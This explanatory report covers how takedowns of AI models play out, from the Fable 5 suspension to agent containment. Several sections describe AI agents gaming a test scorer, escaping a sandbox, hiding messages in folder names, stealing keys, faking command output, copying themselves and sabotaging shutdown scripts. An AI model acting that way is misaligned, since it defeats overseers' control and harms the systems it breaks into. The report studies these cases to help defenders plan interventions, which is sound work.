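Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners had access to it.

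The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of the jailbreak reported by Amazon. It objected that a narrow flaw should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The order did not bar American citizens from using the model, but Anthropic switched it off for them too because it had no reliable way to check nationality and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American tourist in Paris, and the two might have had identical accounts.

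On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were over 100 of them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added the new classifier described earlier. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to other companies' cloud platforms soon afterwards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government intervention suspended general access to a model.

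The order cut off access almost at once. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who recalled that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. But anyone with a copy of an encryption program could run it and pass it on. Fable 5's users had a record of the model's answers but no copy of the model itself, so *r* was 1 in the inequality.

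### Logs saved before the shutdown

Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer, containing the user's requests, the model's replies and the commands it ran. While Fable 5 was offline, some users published these logs on Hugging Face so others could study them or train models on them. One uploader, who did not know whether the model would return, described a collection as the logs they could get "before it was taken away".

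Fable 5 could only have produced the answers in these logs while it was running, between 9 and 12 June. The sessions in that uploader's collection are dated 10 to 13 June. Two are dated 13 June, when the model was already off, so either the clock was set to a time zone ahead of Washington's or a different model answered.

The available dates suggest that the datasets were published after the order. A list by the Hugging Face user owj0421, in *fable5*, includes five datasets bearing Fable 5's name, all last updated about three to seven days after the order. The list gives only the latest update, so some may have first appeared earlier. But the model had been out for just three days, and at least some of the uploaders mention the shutdown.

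The most downloaded dataset was Glint-Research's *Fable-5-traces* (2026), with 4,665 examples. By late June it had about 38,200 of the roughly 54,000 downloads for all five datasets. Download counts can include automated requests and repeat downloads by one person, so the number of people who used the data may be much smaller.

The shutdown seems to have prompted people to publish logs that they would otherwise have left on their disks. But it also stopped them from collecting more, so it may well have reduced the total amount of Fable 5 output available for training. Glint-Research's examples came from about three days of access, and at that rate the same contributors could have collected nearly 30,000 more over the 19 days of the suspension. People also copy models' answers without a ban to prompt them. The first Qwable model, which a developer trained on Glint-Research's data, started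 from a model already trained on the answers of Claude Opus 4.7, which nobody had banned.

### What the 4,665 examples contain

Each example pairs part of a session with the reasoning and action that followed. In 81% of them, the action uses a tool, most often to run a terminal command or edit a file. The remaining 866 are text replies.

The examples are much less varied than one would expect from their number. They come from 60 sessions, one of which supplied 439. A single project accounts for 2,024, or 43% of the total. Qwable's maker described the data as essentially one developer's week of work, though the model had been available for only about half a week.

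Much of the context is also missing. Glint-Research cut the preceding conversation to at most 7,022 characters, and the median length is exactly 7,022, so at least half of the examples hit the limit. The training examples include what Fable 5 did next but often omit the earlier steps that led to it. The full session logs are available separately, but the most convenient file for training contains the shortened version.

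The biggest doubt is whether the reasoning came from Fable 5. Developers who want to copy a strong model value the reasoning written before each answer because it shows more of the method than the answer does. Anthropic's systems normally withhold Fable 5's full reasoning. The maker of Qwable had planned to combine three collections but found that two contained only cryptographic signatures in place of the reasoning, and only Glint-Research's had readable reasoning. He thought Glint-Research might have had a different kind of access or might have generated the reasoning afterwards. If it was generated afterwards, a model trained on it would be learning from another model's reconstruction of Fable 5's reasoning.

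Anthropic had prepared for this sort of copying in other ways too. According to Kilo, the Claude Code source that leaked in March contained a mechanism that inserts fake tool descriptions to spoil training data outsiders collect from Claude's traffic.

Publishing the logs also exposed their owners. The maker of Qwable found two working access keys for another company's AI service, repeated 204 times in the original logs, and removed them from his version. Glint-Research warns that its data includes terminal output and local file paths.

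### What Qwable could learn

Qwable-v1 is a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwable-v1's maker removed six duplicates from Glint-Research's data, leaving 4,659 examples, or about 12 million tokens. The training went through the examples twice on a single graphics processor. He published the model along with compressed versions for ordinary computers.

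Training like this can change a model's habits quickly. The model may start to explain its work in Fable 5's style, read a file before editing it, or run a test after each change, because these patterns recur in thousands of examples. The examples don't repeat the knowledge needed to find an obscure bug or design a new algorithm, which models normally acquire from training on trillions of tokens. Some of the habits may also transfer poorly. The tool commands in the examples use a custom format instead of the one Qwen models normally use, so software made for Qwen may need changes before it can run them.

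The published training figures include a final loss of 0.796, which measures how well the model predicted the text it was training on. It corresponds to an average probability for each token of about

e^(−0.796) ≈ 0.45

The average is the geometric mean. The figure shows that the model had become fairly good at predicting the logs, but the model had already read each example at least once. The figure doesn't measure whether the model could solve a programming problem it hadn't seen.

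To show that Fable 5's capability had spread, somebody would need to test both Qwable and its base model, Qwen3.6, on new problems. A good score for Qwable alone would not be enough, because Qwen3.6 was already capable and the Opus 4.7 data might also have improved Qwable. The training data comes with no such comparison, and Glint-Research cautions that its dataset should not by itself be taken as a claim of capability.

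One developer set out to show how easily people accept such claims. In about three minutes, he trained another model, Qwen3.6-27B, on just ten examples, five from Fable 5 and five from a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7 Coder. He then released it with a neat description, a generated banner and a version number to make it look like a serious attempt to copy both models. None of the statements was false, but together they implied far more work than he had done. He later explained the stunt and advised against using the model for real work. He published no benchmark scores because unexplained scores were part of what he was criticising.

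His experiment shows that the number of models with "Fable" in their descriptions is a very poor measure of how far Fable 5 has spread, though it doesn't prove that 4,659 examples are useless. If *i* includes only models that can do what Fable 5 does, there is no good evidence that the shutdown added any.

### Subliminal learning

A model can sometimes pick up traits from another model's output that a reader would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and asked it to produce lists of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict numerical format, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Harmful tendencies could pass from teacher to student in the same way,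 even after the researchers had removed numbers with obvious bad associations.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, meaning they had started from different weights. If it worked between any two models, the Fable 5 logs would be a bigger concern, because they could transmit traits that no filter would catch, even though they contain only one developer's routine work.

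A simplified version of the researchers' proof explains why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change *d* in those weights. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs. On any given text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights, in one small step of size *η*, by

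*s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together as vectors:

*d*ᵀ*s* = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. Even if the text has nothing to do with owls, the student moves at least partly towards that change, unless the text reveals no difference between the two models.

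The argument holds only if *J* and *d* refer to the same weights in both models. A Qwen model has different weights from Fable 5, and a change that makes one model's answers favor owls has no counterpart in the other. Qwable's earlier training on Opus 4.7's answers doesn't alter this, because that training changed a Qwen model's answers without giving it Claude's weights.

Outsiders who train on the logs will therefore probably copy mainly what is visible in the text. That can include bad habits, such as careless use of powerful commands, but a careful reader might find them. Anthropic would have more reason to worry about hidden traits if it trained one Claude model on another's output, because the two might share a base model.

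### Did users move to Chinese models?

When Fable 5 went offline, users could switch to an open-weight model that no government can turn off, so displacement would not require anyone to copy Fable 5. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, published on 9 July, reports that many became interested in switching, particularly to Chinese models. Its main figure is that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account.

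The order came on 12 June, so it can't explain any decline before then. If the period ran from the start of January to the end of June, 18 of its 181 days came after the day of the order. A steady decline of 22 percentage points would have removed about 2 points in those 18 days even without the order. The decline may not have been steady, and two figures half a year apart can't show whether it sped up after the order.

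A falling share also doesn't mean that the three companies lost customers. If total traffic on OpenRouter doubled over the period, they could have fallen from 55% to 33% while handling 20% more tokens. Price is another likely cause of the fall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter from mid-2025, when closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. Closed models still handled about 80% of tokens, so many customers were willing to pay more for reliability or to avoid the trouble of switching. As open models improved, fewer may have thought the extra cost worthwhile.

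Even daily figures would be hard to interpret, because Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and the launch alone could have caused a sudden rise in the use of Chinese models that week. OpenRouter could separate the effects of the launch and the shutdown by comparing accounts that had used Fable 5 with similar accounts that had used only other closed models. The launch would have affected both groups, while the shutdown would have mainly affected the first. Fable 5's return on 1 July would provide a second test, since people who had left only because of the shutdown would have had a reason to come back.

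The nearest thing to such a study is Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. It tracks 297 developers on GitHub who used Fable 5 during its first three days. When Claude Code helps with a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, it can add a line that names the model. The table gives the share of these developers' Claude-labelled pull requests that named Fable 5:

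| Period | Share naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% named Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available, so most of the recorded switching stayed within one company. But these percentages leave out pull requests that don't mention Claude. A developer who moved entirely to GLM-5.2 would not be counted, so the study can't measure how many people left.

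Few of these developers seem to have had an urgent reason to leave. Hua compared how often their pull requests were accepted within seven days, with and without access to Fable 5, using 8,908 developers who had never used it as a comparison group. Hua estimated that access raised the rate by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. The developers who had used Fable 5 opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension and 4.8 before the release, counting those with and without Claude's name.

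Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, though. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors accepted 95% of the merged work themselves, usually within half an hour. More than nine in ten pull requests were already succeeding before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Fable 5 may have helped with harder tasks in ways this measure misses.

The low share after the model's return does not prove lasting displacement either. The new classifier diverted some harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 at first, and planned to charge extra for it after 7 July, a date it later moved to 12 July. Developers who had been happy with the model could have used it less for either reason.

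The order may have affected people's plans more than it affected which models they used that month. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Hürriyet Daily News that no large company now buys from only one AI developer. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) advises countries that depend on foreign AI to obtain the weights of open models lawfully and maintain the computers to run them, because they could lose access to download sites too. By late July the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Organisations that follow this advice will add copies of other models, not of Fable 5, but no later order will be able to withdraw those copies, which is also the aim of the torrent archives.

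## Stopping AI agents that can act for themselves, 2024 to 2026

In every earlier case, people did the copying or the adapting. Users uploaded deleted models again, and Conficker's author wrote version C after defenders blocked the worm's domains. An AI agent might do both itself. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. If someone blocks one route to its goal, it can look for another without waiting for a programmer to release a new version.

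An agent that could also copy itself might respond to a takedown by making more copies. It would need both the ability to copy itself and a tendency to do so when threatened. There is much better evidence about the ability than about the tendency.

### What an agent needs in order to multiply

An agent first needs a model to run on. It can hold a copy of the weights or send requests to a company that runs the model, as ordinary customers do. It also needs computing power. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too much for most home computers but fits on one data-centre processor. The agent must either get money to rent such hardware or break into a machine that has it. It then has to survive restarts and keep the machine's owner from noticing it.

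RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication in much the same way. Its tasks cover obtaining resources and model weights, setting up a model on new computers, and persisting. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks with ten attempts at each task.

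Allowing ten attempts makes a task much easier to pass. A model that succeeds once in 15 attempts on average would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time, since 1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50. A real agent might have only one chance before somebody noticed it, and it would have to complete every stage. With a 50% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. RepliBench scored the stages separately, so it couldn't show how often a model would complete all of them.

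### Replication tests

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested a simple version of the whole process in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told agents built on two open-weight models to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in five of ten attempts, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in nine of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen.

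The set-up removed most of the obstacles to copying. The agent's working folder contained all the files it needed to copy, and the machine was powerful enough to run two full models at once. The agent didn't have to break in anywhere, pay for anything or hide. Even so, one agent failed because it suspected that the program running its own model was conflicting with the copy, and shut that program down.

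The same paper describes an agent that copied itself to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had scripted this response. Their code detected the shutdown signal and ordered the agent to replicate before it stopped. The paper identifies the signal as SIGKILL, but Linux programs can't intercept SIGKILL, so the test presumably used a signal they can intercept or some other warning. An actual SIGKILL would have given the agent no time to respond.

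In the team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the researchers acknowledge that they assigned the replication task themselves to keep control of the experiments. They point out that a criminal could give an agent the same order. That is a good reason to measure capability, but neither study shows whether an agent would copy itself unprompted.

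Air and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit Palisade Research, made the test harder in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a second computer over a network and set up a working model there, along with the harness that turns a model into an agent. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table gives results for six of the ten models they tested:

| Model | Runs in which it didn't refuse | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
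|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy theirs, because those weights stayed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can spread another company's model.

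The improvement within nine months is striking, but the targets were easy. Each had one deliberate flaw of a common type and no further defences, and the researchers had made sure that its hardware could run the models. Most machines that an agent could break into on the internet lack a processor that can do so. The agents were also following an order, as in Shanghai.

Some copies made further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 9% when a copy attacked a second target and 6% at a third. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. Without human help, it copied itself to the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and then India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. One completed chain doesn't establish how often such chains would succeed.

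AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that doesn't delay a release.

### How fast defenders would have to remove copies

If copies can make more copies, removing one also prevents those that would have descended from it. The inequality used so far, *i* > *rC*, needs adjusting here because it assumes that people will make *n* new copies with or without the takedown.

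Suppose that defenders remove a share *r* of *C* copies, and that each survivor makes *m* new ones before the next sweep. The total before that sweep is then:

(1 − *r*)*C*(1 + *m*)

The number of copies shrinks only if (1 − *r*)(1 + *m*) is less than 1, where *m* is the number of attempts each copy makes multiplied by its success rate. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%, three attempts make *m* about 1, so defenders would have to remove more than half of the copies in every sweep. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts to reach the same *m*.

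A sweep that removes too few copies hasn't necessarily backfired. With *m* = 1 and *r* = 0.4, the number still grows by 20%, but it would have doubled if nobody had acted. Backfire requires the survivors to react. Suppose the removal prompts each of them to make *m*′ copies instead of *m*. The total exceeds what it would have been without the removal if:

*m*′ > (*m* + *r*)/(1 − *r*)

With *m* = 1, a sweep that removes half of the copies backfires only if the survivors more than triple their rate of copying. If the sweep removes 90%, each survivor would have to make more than 19 copies instead of one. So if the agents react at all, a partial takedown is much more likely to backfire than a nearly complete one.

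### Tests of whether models resist being stopped

In 2025, Palisade Research tested how AI models react to being shut down. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut down the computer they were using. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions on how to respond. When told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

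Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had simply received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. They repeated the test with instructions that made clear the shutdown took priority, and the sabotage disappeared. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the original result, but it doesn't explain every case.

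These models interfered with a script on a test computer but did not copy themselves, and their developers could still have switched them off. Two other studies that Air and colleagues cite did find attempts at copying. In 2024, Meinke and others found that leading models sometimes tried to copy what they took to be their weights to another server when they learned that a new model would replace them. Concern about such behaviour has since led to promises to preserve retired models. In 2025, Zhang and others gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models attempted to replicate. Both situations were artificial, but the results make it harder to dismiss the possibility that an agent would react to a takedown.

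### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

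Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

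The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden text, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about that scorer. Survival doesn't seem to have been their motive. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help others.

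The agents' message board was on a server that supplied them with software packages. Many agents shared this server, so one could leave a note there for another to find. They had begun leaving notes in May, during training. The server also gave them a way to reach the internet.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the flaws the attackers used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen passwords and access keys. The company did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

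On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to the ExploitGym tests. The next day it found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. This was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had already revoked some of the keys.

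### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Heavy use by the agents crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI then made its first serious attempt at containment:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What agents could still use |
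|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' passwords and switched to a clean replacement | Folders on the new server, whose names could carry messages, and flaws nobody had found yet |
| 19–20 July | Stopped ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the server used for messages | The same family of models, in other work |
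| 23–25 July | Reported that it had shut down the whole family, then stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | One version that the shutdown had missed |
| 29 July | Shut down that version | Nothing known |

The replacement server contained none of the old messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents had built a new board. They had written messages in files on the old board, but now they put them in the names of empty folders. This required only the basic access they needed to install software.

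The shutdown that began on 19 July was much more thorough, but OpenAI had trouble finding every version of its own model. One version, which it shut down on 29 July, was still available six days after the company thought it had stopped them all. OpenAI also moved stored copies of the main model's weights from their original locations to restricted storage.

### The second break-in on 19 July

On the day of the alert, agents running on a different internal model took administrator control of OpenAI's package server using files that earlier agents had left there, so they did not have to find a new flaw. The earlier agents had stolen a key that the server used to verify administrators and had left it, with the means to decrypt it and code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone on the system could read.

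From there, they gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's cloud computers, read hundreds of stored passwords and keys, and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep a program running on the server, because they could create new administrator passes at any time.

Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had stopped running a week earlier. Stopping an agent therefore doesn't remove the results of its work. Another agent can use them, even if it runs on a different model and the two were never active at the same time. Counting only running agents during a takedown would overlook these results.

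The clean replacement of 6 July had at least delayed the agents, which would otherwise have started with the access they had gained in June. Those that started on the evening of 7 July took about five and a half days to gain administrator access to the new server, compared with 45 days on the old one, counting from the first message in May. Changes other than the replacement could explain the faster access. By July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, and its training had rewarded some models for probing their surroundings.

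### Whether stopping some agents made others spread

After OpenAI tried to close the message board, a new version quickly appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents "proved to be persistent" and created it, but the agents that built it were new ones, started after OpenAI had erased the old messages. One of them founded the main board while looking for help with an impossible task, and didn't know that others had started a different board about five hours earlier. That agents started two boards independently within hours suggests that agents in this position would have found a way to communicate even if OpenAI had closed nothing.

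Training probably contributed to the board's return. OpenAI says the model learned to use improvised channels during the weeks when the first board was open, and that training reinforced the habit. Removing the board didn't change the weights, so the next agents started with the same tendency. The board's return was a rebound in this report's terms, and the agents used a new method because OpenAI had closed the old one. Nothing suggests the new board became larger than the old one would have been with the same number of agents.

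A sudden stop on 12 July is a better test of whether losing some agents makes the others step up their efforts, because many agents were still active afterwards. At about 01:30 UTC a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, probably because of an outside process that Wijk and colleagues could not identify. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply rather than rising, although the remaining agents still managed to join Hugging Face's private network that evening and download some of its source code.

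This wasn't a controlled experiment. The agents had found little information about the scorer, which may also have reduced their interest in Hugging Face. The agents that stopped had been among the most active, so total activity would have fallen even if each remaining agent had become somewhat more active.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At least two of them apparently mistook the lock-out for a temporary fault and decided to wait, and another posted on the board that a stolen key no longer worked. Around the same time, agents went back to attacking OpenAI's package server. The lock-out may have driven them there, but they had been attacking the server on and off since May.

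The closest thing to a deliberate reaction came from an agent that considered keeping a method to itself "to avoid swarm and service patch". It expected that if many agents used the method, somebody would fix the flaw. Like the people who archived models before Civitai's ban, it was anticipating a takedown, but withholding the method would have slowed its spread.

There is thus no evidence that stopping some agents caused others to spread, though the records have gaps. At least 7% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined had replaced the output of some commands in those records with fakes. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. Their investigation stopped at 13 July, before the second break-in and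 OpenAI's main shutdown.

OpenAI could test directly whether agents react when others in their group are stopped. It could run many groups of cooperating agents in a properly isolated environment, stop a random half of the agents in some groups, and leave the other groups alone. It would have evidence of a reaction if the surviving agents, on average, sent more messages, saved more files or tried more often to reach other machines than agents in the untouched groups.

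### Hosted and self-held agents

The agents reached computers at several companies, but their model stayed on OpenAI's servers. The model chose the commands, and the agents used outside machines to run them and pass on data. One of the programs the agents left at Hugging Face checked for new instructions every five seconds. Once the agents stopped sending them, it had no instructions to carry out, like a Conficker infection after defenders had cut off its author.

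An agent like this is hosted, so copying its harness to another machine doesn't make it independent. Pan and colleagues explain that the copy still depends on the maker's server and stops when the server does. An agent is self-held if it runs its own copy of the weights on a machine that its maker doesn't control. A hosted agent can also create an independent agent without moving itself, by installing an open-weight model on another machine, as Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test.

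| Arrangement | Who can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Its maker | Stolen keys, messages and programs on other machines |
| Hosted agent that has installed an open-weight model elsewhere | Its maker can stop the original, but not the installed model | A different agent with its own weights |
| Self-held agent | Whoever controls each machine it runs on | Any copy that nobody has found |

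For a hosted agent, *r* can reach 1 in a single step, as it did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, but the maker has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, but the agents had reached the internet eleven days before that. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported at the start of September that AI labs could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments. If agents got out with a copy of the model's weights, the maker could no longer stop them all at once.

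Defenders facing self-held agents would have to find each machine, and copies that could pass information to one another would, like a peer-to-peer botnet, have no central server to seize. Defenders would have some advantages over the people who fought botnets. Malware can fit in a few kilobytes on a cheap camera, whereas even the smallest model to replicate in Palisade's tests needed tens of gigabytes and an expensive processor. Cloud companies own many of the suitable machines and can see who is using them. A copy running on stolen hardware would also use capacity that the owner pays for and would probably notice was missing.

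Public model hosts are another point of control, but a weak one. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent, unprompted, downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Deleting the model from Hugging Face would block that route, but an agent that already had the weights could still send them directly, as most of the successful agents did.

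## How an intervention plan can allow for backfire

Rough estimates of the quantities in the inequality *a* + *i* > *rC* are often enough to choose between two plans for stopping a misbehaving model, where *C* is the number of copies that exist, *r* is the share that a takedown removes, *a* is the number of copies people make because they expect the takedown, and *i* is the number it prompts afterwards. Whoever has to stop the model will seldom know exactly how many copies exist or how people will respond, but a developer, host or regulator can prepare most of the estimates before anything goes wrong.

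1. List who holds copies. A developer should include versions saved during training, cloud companies that run the model on its behalf and partners that have the weights. OpenAI took six days to find one version of a model it thought it had stopped entirely.
2. Work out which copies a single action can reach at the same moment. Nadji and colleagues' procedure for botnets looks for the malware's backups before anyone seizes a domain, and a search for backup copies of a model should come first for the same reason.
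3. Predict who will notice. Users of a popular service notice a shutdown within minutes. The deletion of one obscure file may pass without comment unless its maker has a following.
4. Predict how the operator or the model will react. An operator may harden the next version, as Conficker's author did. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that an AI system that expects a replacement soon may take significant risks.
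5. Identify the substitutes, and estimate how much harm each would do compared with the original.
6. Choose how to measure the result before acting. This means counting copies for a few weeks beforehand if there is time, finding a similar model that nobody plans to remove, and fixing the date of the final count.

Two invented cases show how much the decision depends on each estimate.

### A model on one company's servers

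Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents for its customers, and some have started breaking into other computers without being told to. As far as the company knows, nobody else has the model's weights. Shutting it down would stop all the agents at once, so *r* is 1 and *rC* is 1,000.

Customers then replace 600 of the agents with ones that run on an open-weight model and do a tenth as much harm. Others train an imitation on saved logs and run 200 agents on it, each a fifth as harmful as the original. Counting each substitute as a fraction of a copy gives:

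*i* = 600 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.2 = 100

The shutdown leaves the equivalent of 100 harmful agents instead of 1,000. The quality of the imitation makes little difference, since *i* would be only 260 even if the imitation were as harmful as the original. The shutdown would backfire only if the open-weight agents were more than 1.6 times as harmful as the ones they replaced. That could happen, because nobody would be monitoring them, but the company would need good evidence before leaving its own agents running for that reason.

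A stolen copy of the weights could change the decision. Suppose the shutdown has a probability *p* of prompting a thief to publish the weights, and 20,000 people would then run the model. On average, this would add 20,000*p* copies, which is more than the 900 the shutdown would otherwise eliminate if *p* is above 4.5%. The probability excludes cases where the thief would have published anyway.

The company could search its access records for signs of theft before acting. Waiting can't increase *r*, which is already 1, so its only benefit is the information from the search. A three-day search would allow 2,700 agent-days of harm, a tenth of what the shutdown would prevent in a month. Cutting off the agents' internet access during the search would prevent much of that harm.

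### An open-weight model with a thousand outside copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of a dangerous open-weight model exist outside its developer's control. The largest host has 400, two smaller hosts have 300 between them, and the other 300 are on private machines that nobody can reach. Each day, another 25 people download the model from the largest host and keep it on their own machines.

News of a takedown would lead 300 people to save full copies from whatever source they could find. It would also lead people to make 400 weak imitations. If each imitation counts as a tenth of a copy, *i* is 340.

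The developer can ask the largest host to remove the model today, or wait until all three hosts are ready to act together. The result depends on what the 25 daily downloaders do when they find the largest host's copies gone. The table gives the number of copies after 30 days:

| Decision | If downloaders give up | If they use another host |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Remove from the largest host today | 940 | 1,690 |
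| Remove from all three after 5 days | 765 | 765 |
| Remove from all three after 15 days | 1,015 | 1,015 |

If downloaders give up, acting on the largest host today works well, and waiting for the other two is better only if they are ready within 12 days. If downloaders go elsewhere, acting on one host achieves almost nothing. It backfires if an imitation counts for more than a quarter of a copy, because the 400 imitations and 300 new copies then outweigh the 400 copies removed. Waiting 15 days to act on all three hosts would be far better.

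The developer therefore needs to know what downloaders do when a model disappears, which a host could learn from its records of an earlier removal. Secrecy also matters because, if downloaders would give up when the model disappears, a five-day wait stops being worthwhile once leaks about the plan lead more than 175 people to save copies in advance.

Counting copies on a single date ignores the harm they do before then. During a five-day wait, the 400 copies on the largest host stay available. If criminals are already using the model in an attack, that could be reason enough to act on one host immediately, even if doing so leads to more copies later.

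### What each option reveals and leaves behind

A developer that controls access to a model has many options short of a shutdown. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list restrictions on who can use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes. Their plan would also let a developer keep a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. They warn that a shutdown can cause displacement by breaking customers' applications and sending those customers to a competitor. Their plan doesn't cover open-weight models, for which they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

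| Option | What it reveals | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | That something is wrong, to every user at once | Customers in need of a substitute, and anything that agents stored elsewhere |
| Slower or restricted access | The new limit, to those who reach it | A working model, and time for its users to prepare |
| Quiet repair | Little, unless somebody compares the versions | Old copies whose holders have had no warning |
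| Simultaneous action on all hosts | Nothing beforehand, if every host keeps the secret | Private copies |
| Narrow notices | Which copies the sender has found | Copies missing from the list |
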